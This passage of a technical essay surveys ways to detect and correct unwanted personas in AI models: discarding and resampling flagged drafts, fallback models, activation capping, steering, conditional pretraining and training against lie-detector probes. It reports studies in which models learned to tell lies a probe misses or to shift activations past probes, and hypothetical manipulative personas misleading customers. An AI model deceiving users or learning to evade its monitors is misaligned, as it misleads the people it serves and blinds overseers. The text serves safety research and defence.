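*Backtracking for Safety* (2025) argues that it is wasteful to discard pages of text for a single toxic phrase, and trains models to go back to any point and replace only the faulty part. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) has the model state how many of the preceding tokens to delete. Both methods rely on the model to recognise its own fault and decide to go back, which a character that means to deceive might not do.

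Cutting at the point where the score began to rise is a reasonable compromise. With a moving average, the system can return to the last token at which the average was still at its usual level. *Do Uncertainty Signals Help?* (2026) studied a programming system that similarly separated detecting a problem from deciding how far to go back. The system ran automatic checks for errors after each statement. If the code failed twice in a row at the same place, the system used the model's uncertainty about its tokens to help decide how far to go back.

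Discarding only part of a draft also changes the distribution the loop samples from. Suppose half of the drafts begin with opening X and half with opening Y. After X, 90% of the drafts turn out bad, and after Y none do. The detector catches 99% of the bad drafts and never flags a good one. If the system discards flagged drafts whole, it removes most drafts that begin with X, and 0.8% of released answers are bad. If it keeps the opening and redraws only the rest, half of the released answers still begin with X, and 4.1% are bad. So an opening that looks harmless can be worth discarding if it often leads to bad drafts.

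A sensible policy would be to resample from the point where the score began to rise, resample the whole answer if that fails, and use the fallback if that fails too. No published test compares these restart points for a persona detector. If the service streams its output, the system can't resample words the user has already read. It also can't resample the model's earlier replies, so in the conversation with the god, even a completely new answer would follow hours of text in the god's voice.

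An ordinary transformer stores intermediate results for each token separately, so the system can rewind by deleting the latest ones. Some newer models have layers that instead keep a running summary of the text, and the system can't remove the last few words from it. *CLOSE* (2026) handles this in Qwen3.5 by saving copies of the summary for the last 16 steps. After it restored a copy, the model's next 30 tokens were identical to those of an uninterrupted run in all 16 tests. When the model instead reread the text from the beginning, tiny rounding differences changed the continuation in three of the 16. Such differences hardly matter when the purpose is to get a new draft, but rereading a long conversation takes more computing than restoring a copy.

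### Actions that can't be redrawn

If an agent has already cancelled a customer's contract, discarding the text of that command doesn't restore the contract. It can make things worse, because the model then has no record of the cancellation and might tell the customer that her contract is still running, or send a second cancellation for another line.

The system therefore has to check each command before it runs. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a system that does this while the model is still writing the command. If part of the command breaks a rule, the system goes back to the last acceptable part, such as one argument of a function, instead of restarting the command. The rules cover the order of actions and the state of the task. Software can easily test a rule such as "check the customer's identity first", but not a character's motives.

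Once a command has run, its record has to stay in the text. If the detector raises the alarm later, the operator can undo whatever is reversible, add a note about what happened, and continue. The earlier steps may still be in the bad character's voice, so it may be safer for a different model or a person to take over.

### When the drafts run out

The fallback matters most in the conversations where the model is most likely to misbehave. The simplest fallback is a refusal. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) tested a probe that reads the first few tokens of an answer, stops the model if they look harmful, and substitutes a fixed refusal. Against attacks that force the answer to begin with compliance, this cut the success rate to 0% on all seven models. Resampling did far worse in the experiments by Qiu and colleagues, although the models and tests differed. A request for a bomb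 recipe should be refused anyway, so refusing at once loses nothing.

A customer who wants to cancel her contract is making a legitimate request, so a refusal would be absurd and would also serve the manipulative character's purpose. A fixed message with the notice period and a link to the form would be better. The company can write such messages for the most common requests, but not for everything customers might ask.

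Another model can answer unexpected questions. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a large service that works this way. When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, classifiers flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by training on its answers. Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, answered the flagged requests, and the service told users when this happened. Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to flag too much, but fewer than 5% of sessions switched to Opus. The company considers an answer from Opus a far better experience than a refusal from Fable.

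Telling users about the switch turned out to be important. Anthropic had limited Fable 5 for AI research without telling them. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage", and that it reversed the policy within days. According to WinBuzzer (2026), Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong trade-off" and said that users would now be able to see when flagged requests went to Opus 4.8. A phone company that silently replaced its model's answers could expect similar complaints if customers found out.

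Anthropic switches to Opus 4.8 for questions about hacking because it is less capable, and therefore safer. That reason doesn't fully apply to unwanted characters, because a weaker model isn't necessarily more honest. The second model would also read the same conversation that led the first to take on an unwanted character. Iyengar found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B, which come from different companies, tended to fail on the same maths problems, with a correlation of 0.80 between their success rates. It is unknown whether models also tend to adopt the same characters. The operator would have to measure this, and would need a separate detector for the second model's activations.

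The last option is to hand the conversation to a person, who can understand an odd request and notice if the customer is upset. But people are slow and expensive, so it matters how many conversations reach them. Few ordinary conversations should have all three drafts discarded, unless false alarms cluster on certain requests. An operator who sees many more fallbacks than the formula predicts has probably found a kind of request on which the detector is always wrong.

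### Related methods that researchers have measured

No one has published a test that combines a persona detector with resampling, but several methods use parts of this approach.

In best-of-N sampling, the system draws N answers and picks the one with the highest score. Picking the highest-scoring draft among those that pass a detector can make the detector less effective than it would be if the system released the first draft that passed. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, drew 256 answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for each of 714 harmful prompts. A safety filter removed answers it classified as unsafe, and a reward model, which rates how good an answer is, picked the best of the rest. A separate classifier then judged whether the chosen answer was safe.

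When the system drew one answer at a time, 9.1% of the answers that passed the filter were unsafe. When it chose among 256, the figure rose to 13.4%, because the reward model tended to favour the unsafe answers that the filter had missed. With a different reward model and the same answers and filter, the figure fell to 6.8%. Picking at random from the answers that passed caused no rise, and releasing the first answer that passes is equivalent to picking at random.

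The danger could be greater with a manipulative character, whose answers may be unusually warm and persuasive. If the phone company wants to choose the best of several drafts that passed, it should first check how manipulative drafts score on quality. Choosing the draft with the lowest detector score isn't safe either. When nearly every draft is bad, the company would pick the one the detector is worst at recognising.

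Other researchers have used activations to choose between answers. *Lightweight Latent Verifiers for Efficient Meta-Generation Strategies* (2025) trains small classifiers on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B to predict whether its answer to a maths problem is correct, and averages their scores over several layers and tokens. *HSRM* (2026) uses the activations at the end of each step to score N solutions and selects the highest-scoring one. These methods show that activations can guide the choice between drafts, but a wrong answer to a maths problem is easier to label than a manipulative answer. *Features as Rewards* (2026) is closer to the safeguard in one respect, because its probes flag invented names and facts while the model is writing. Other probes then grade the model's attempts to correct or retract them.

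The method most similar to the whole loop of detecting, discarding and resampling is *CARE*, from Alibaba's Qwen team (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025). It withholds the latest 40 tokens from the user while a second model checks the text for harmful content every 20 tokens. If the second model finds any, the system deletes the 40 tokens, rewinds the first model and tries again, up to five times. The second model reads only text, and it looks for harmful content regardless of which character is speaking.

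After rewinding, Hu and colleagues' method steers the new text instead of simply sampling again. In their preferred version, the model first writes a short criticism of what it had said, which stays in the text to guide what follows. With this criticism, 4.5% of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's answers were harmful, compared with 12.3% without intervention. Users waited an average of 57 tokens, including 40 for the initial buffer.

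## Correcting the model instead of discarding its output

A discard loop can only choose among drafts that the model would write anyway. In the conversation with the god, 999 of every 1,000 drafts are bad, so the loop has very few good ones to choose from. A developer could instead use the detector's signal to change what the model writes, by adjusting its activations during generation or by training it differently.

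### Capping the drift

*The Assistant Axis* describes a correction called activation capping. It uses the direction that runs from the average role-played character to the ordinary Assistant, and it stops the activations from moving too far toward the characters. At every token, in each of the chosen layers, the software does the following:

1. Project the activation **a** onto the axis **v**, which has length 1.
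2. Compare the result with a preset floor, τ.
3. If the result is at or above the floor, leave the activation alone. If it is below, add just enough of **v** to bring it up to the floor.

As a formula,

**a**′ = **a** + max(τ − **a** · **v**, 0) **v**

Suppose **v** = (0.6, 0.8) and τ = 5. The activation (4, 7) has a projection of 8, so it stays the same. The activation (1, 3) has a projection of 3, so the software adds 2**v** and gets (2.2, 4.6), whose projection is 5. The component at right angles to the axis doesn't change.

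To choose the floor, the researchers measured projections in 912,000 samples of the models answering as the Assistant or in other roles. Of the four floors they tried, the 25th percentile gave the best compromise between safety and ability, and it is close to the Assistant's own average. Capping helped only when they applied it to several layers at once. They used 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, all well past the middle of the network.

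The researchers tested capping on 1,100 prompts that assign the model a persona to get a harmful answer out of it. Harmful answers fell by nearly 60%, with no loss on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. But without capping, these prompts had worked 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, so after a 60% cut the models would still give harmful answers to about a quarter to a third of them. The researchers also used these same tests to choose the best settings, which probably makes the result look better than it should.

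They then replayed some of the conversations that had gone wrong, with capping on from the first message. Qwen gave measured answers to the user who believed he was uncovering a mind inside it, and Llama's replies acknowledged the distress of the user who spoke of leaving the world behind. These replays show that capping can prevent drift, but they didn't test whether turning it on after hours of drift would bring the Assistant back.

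Capping would probably not stop the phone company's model from giving a false warning in the Assistant's usual tone, because the activations might never fall below the floor.

### Steering away from a predicted failure

Karnik and Bansal steer with the same network that they use to predict offensive text before it appears. It estimates V, the lowest safety margin that the reply will reach. While V is above a threshold α, the system does nothing. Once V falls to α or below, the system tries out random changes to the activation, up to a maximum length R, and keeps the one with the highest predicted V:

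**u** = 0 if V(**a**) > α; otherwise the **u** with |**u**| ≤ R that makes V(**a** + **u**) highest

On prompts that had led to offensive replies, steering made between 54% and 85% of the replies inoffensive, depending on the model. Across all prompts, it raised the share of inoffensive replies from Llama 2 7B from 90.1% to 95.9%.

Some of the steered text is inoffensive because it is nonsense. In one example, Llama 2 generated a question about how the reader would feel "in the shoes of a 5000mm snowstorm". For Qwen2-1.5B, the researchers allowed changes with a length of up to 100, although the longest activation they measured at that layer was 80.

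The results may also look better than they are, because the classifier that judged the replies had supplied the training labels for V. This kind of steering searches for activations that V rates as safe, including any it rates wrongly, whereas redrawing lets the detector's errors through only when they come up by chance.

### What steering costs

Steering needs no second draft, so a service can stream its answers without interruption. It can also make a good answer more likely in a conversation where nearly every fresh draft would be bad. But it alters good answers too. Because the floor is so close to the Assistant's average, capping must change many tokens in ordinary answers. It might also make the novelist's con man too tame, and none of the four ability tests measured fiction.

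Discarding output leaves the network unchanged, so every answer the system releases is one the model could have written without the safeguard, and the detector reads the same kind of activations that its developers tested it on. Capping, which keeps the projection onto the Assistant Axis from falling below a floor, can interfere with detection. A detector that read the axis after the cap would report no serious drift, whatever the model was writing.

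An operator could combine the two by writing the first draft normally and capping only the redraws. If capping removed 60% of the bad drafts in the conversation with the god, about 40% of all drafts would still be bad. With the sensitive detector (*r* = 0.99, *f* = 0.05), the bad share of the drafts that pass would be

0.4 × 0.01 / (0.4 × 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.95) ≈ 0.7%

Without capping, it is 91%. The loop would also need fewer than two capped drafts on average, instead of 91 uncapped ones. Nobody has tested this combination, and the operator would have to remeasure the detector's recall on capped drafts.

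### Teaching the model a label it may not write

A developer can also train the model to distinguish good text from bad during pre-training. Conditional training, the method behind Dearnaley's 2023 proposal, does this by labelling bad passages and then preventing the model from writing the label.

Dearnaley argues for this method in *How to Control an LLM's Behavior (why my P(DOOM) went down)*, citing experiments on small models in which it did better than four other ways of training out bad behaviour. One of these, deleting the bad text, tended to make the models less capable. He also argues that the labelling is easier than it sounds, because the labeller has to recognise deceit by people who weren't trying to fool the labeller, while a detector for a very capable AI may face an opponent that adapts. An operator can also allow a label in one setting and ban it in another, so the model could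 write a con man for the novelist without playing one to the phone company's customers.

In an ideal case, banning the label has the same effect as discarding. Suppose 1% of passages in some context are deceitful and the labeller catches 90% of them, with no false alarms. A model that had learned these proportions perfectly would write a labelled lie 0.9% of the time and an unlabelled one 0.1% of the time. Banning the label removes the labelled lies, so 0.1 / 99.1, or about 0.1%, of the remaining passages are deceitful. Discarding with a detector that had 90% recall and no false positives would leave the same share. Conditional training avoids the redraws but still lets through the lies the labeller missed.

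Maini, Goyal and colleagues tested a version of this method in *Safety Pretraining* (2025), using models with 1.7 billion parameters. They inserted a label for harmful content at random points in harmful training passages. When the model generates text, the program develops several continuations at once, and at each step it drops the half that the model gives the highest probability of producing the label next. This resembles discarding drafts, but it happens at every token and uses the model's own prediction of the label instead of a separate detector.

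The researchers then fine-tuned the models on maths problems, which tends to undo safety training, and sent them harmful requests. The model with ordinary pre-training complied with 38.8% of them. Rewriting harmful passages to explain the harm, and adding refusals and moral lessons to the training text, lowered the compliance rate to 20.0%. The full method, which also used the label and the search, lowered it to 8.4%. Training on only the safest text raised it to 43.8%, perhaps because that model had never learned how to respond to harmful material.

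When Maini and colleagues introduced the label only in later fine-tuning, the model complied with about 30% of the requests. That model had gone through ordinary pre-training, so the timing of the label may not explain the whole difference.

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) compared starting the interventions at different points in pre-training. With the search that avoids the label, starting at the beginning generally gave the safest answers, though the models refused slightly more harmless requests. Starting early also made safe and harmful text easier to separate with a linear probe. Conditional training might therefore make an activation detector more accurate, and a developer could use both.

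Both studies used small models and a label for harmful content, and neither tested a label for deceit or an unwanted character. Dearnaley acknowledges that someone has to name each kind of bad behaviour in advance, that classifiers make mistakes, and that skilled attackers may still get through. Changing a label also means repeating at least part of the pre-training, which a phone company that rents its model can't do.

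### Training on what the detector flags

The most direct correction is to train the model not to write what the detector flags, but the model may learn to evade the detector instead. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025), a FAR.AI study, measured when each outcome occurs.

The researchers built DolusChat, a dataset of about 65,000 simulated conversations. Each conversation has background facts, a user's question and two answers, one truthful and one that contradicts the facts. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the incident, while the other denies it and adds that usage is up 12%.

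The experiment had four steps:

1. Train a probe on the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, using 5% of the examples.
2. Run the probe on the remaining answers. Give a truthful answer a reward of 1, a lie that the probe catches −1, and a lie that it misses 2.
3. Turn these rewards into simulated human choices between the two answers.
4. Train the model on the choices, then count how often it lies in new conversations.

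The reward of 2 represents people who prefer a pleasing lie as long as nothing alerts them to it. The simulated person prefers the truthful answer with probability

P(truth) = exp(R_truth) / (exp(R_truth) + exp(R_lie))

This is 88% if the probe catches the lie and 27% if it doesn't.

These rewards don't favour lying in general. If the probe has recall *r*, a lie chosen at random earns 2(1 − *r*) − *r* = 2 − 3*r* on average, which is 0.05 at a recall of 65%. A truthful answer earns 1, which is more than the random lie whenever recall is above one third. Above that threshold, lying earns more than telling the truth only if the model learns which lies the probe misses.

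Some of the models learned this. The results depended on the probe's recall, on the training method and on how closely training tied the model to an honest starting point. These figures come from the paper and from FAR.AI's summary, *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025):

| Training | Share of answers that were lies |
|---|---|
| GRPO, recall of 60% to 70% | over 85% |
| GRPO, recall above 80% | under 25% |
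| GRPO, recall of about 68%, weakest tie to the starting model | up to 95% |
| GRPO, recall of about 68%, strongest tie | as low as 25% |
| DPO, realistic recall | under 25% |

In GRPO, the model writes several answers to each question and learns from their scores, so it can learn which lies the detector misses. In DPO, it learns from fixed pairs of answers without trying out its own, so it has much less chance to find those lies.

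The tie to the starting model is a penalty that GRPO subtracts from the reward:

return = reward − β × D

D measures how far the model's answers have moved from those of the reference model, and β sets how strong the penalty is. Developers normally use this penalty to keep the text from degenerating. In this experiment, it also kept the model's answers honest, at least when recall was mediocre.

Cundy and Gleave recommend training with a lie detector only if its recall is above 90%, and they favour methods like DPO and a strong penalty. They also advise keeping a separate detector out of training to check whether the model has adapted to the first.

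Many detectors don't meet the first condition. Apollo's probe for strategic deception had 73% recall with its corrected threshold, close to the level at which the GRPO models became mostly deceptive. The DolusChat probe's task was easier than most because the lies in training and in use were of the same kind. The study used one dataset, simulated raters and models of at most 8 billion parameters. Cundy and Gleave expect larger models to need fewer examples to learn which lies a detector misses, though detectors may also improve with scale.

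In their experiment, the probe always took the original model's activations as input, so the trained models evaded it by changing how they worded their answers. Models can also learn to produce activations that a detector misclassifies. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) reports that training on a probe's score made the original probe much worse at detection, even when the training suppressed the cheating. A newly fitted linear probe could detect the cheating again, but an operator would first have to notice that the old one had failed.

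*Features as Rewards* used probe scores as rewards for correcting or retracting invented facts. The complete system reduced invented facts in Gemma 3 12B by 58%. Only 10 percentage points of that reduction came from the model inventing less in the first place, and the rest came from corrections it made after a probe flagged a claim.

During training, these reward probes read the activations of the original model, which the training could not change. Cundy and Gleave took the same precaution, and some of their models still learned to evade the probe, so the precaution isn't enough by itself. The results may differ because DolusChat's simulated raters preferred an undetected lie to the truth, a preference that wasn't built into the other experiment.

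### Keeping verdicts out of training

Dearnaley advises abandoning a training run that shows signs of deceit, and not editing the model on that evidence. This is stricter than FAR.AI's advice. Cundy and Gleave's results suggest that it is too cautious for a detector with very high recall, but sensible for most existing detectors.

Restarting also favours models that pass the detector, but much more weakly than training on the detector's output does. A developer who restarts uses one verdict per run, while training can use many thousands.

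The practical rule is to keep discarded drafts, and the detector's results on them, out of training data and rewards so that the detector can remain an independent check on the model.

A company could easily break this rule by accident. Suppose the phone company fine-tunes its next model on a log of the replies customers received. The log contains no discarded drafts, but every reply in it has passed the detector. At the sensitive setting, about one reply in 95,000 is manipulative, and the detector missed all of these. A model that imitated the log perfectly would write manipulative replies at the same rate, and the detector would catch few or none of them.

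Customers would be no safer than before, because the old model and the detector together already gave them one manipulative reply in 95,000. The company would need fewer redraws but would lose most of its protection against that character becoming more common. There would be fewer alarms, which could easily look like success. The damage might be smaller in practice, because retraining also changes the activations, so the detector might catch some replies it used to miss.

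Verdicts can reach the training in other ways:

- Customers rate only the replies they see, all of which passed. They may give high ratings to a manipulative reply that they don't recognise, much like the simulated raters in the DolusChat experiment.
- Human raters may see the detector's alarms while they judge answers. Cundy and Gleave point out that this is equivalent to the procedure they tested.
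- A developer may pair each discarded draft with its replacement, as a cheap example of a worse and a better answer.
- If the safeguard is running during reinforcement learning, a discarded draft can't complete the task and earns no reward.
- A team may choose between versions of a model by counting which one sets off fewer alarms.

To avoid these problems, the company can keep the customers' questions and throw away the answers. The model answers the questions again in a test environment with the detector off, and people who haven't seen any verdicts judge the new answers.

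The company should still store the discarded drafts, separately from its training data. It can use them to build better detectors and to find out which conversations bring out an unwanted character. If it finds a faulty instruction in the system prompt this way, it can correct the instruction without training the model. It should then check the new drafts with human reviewers or a second detector, because fewer alarms from the first detector could mean either that the character has gone or that the detector no longer recognises it.
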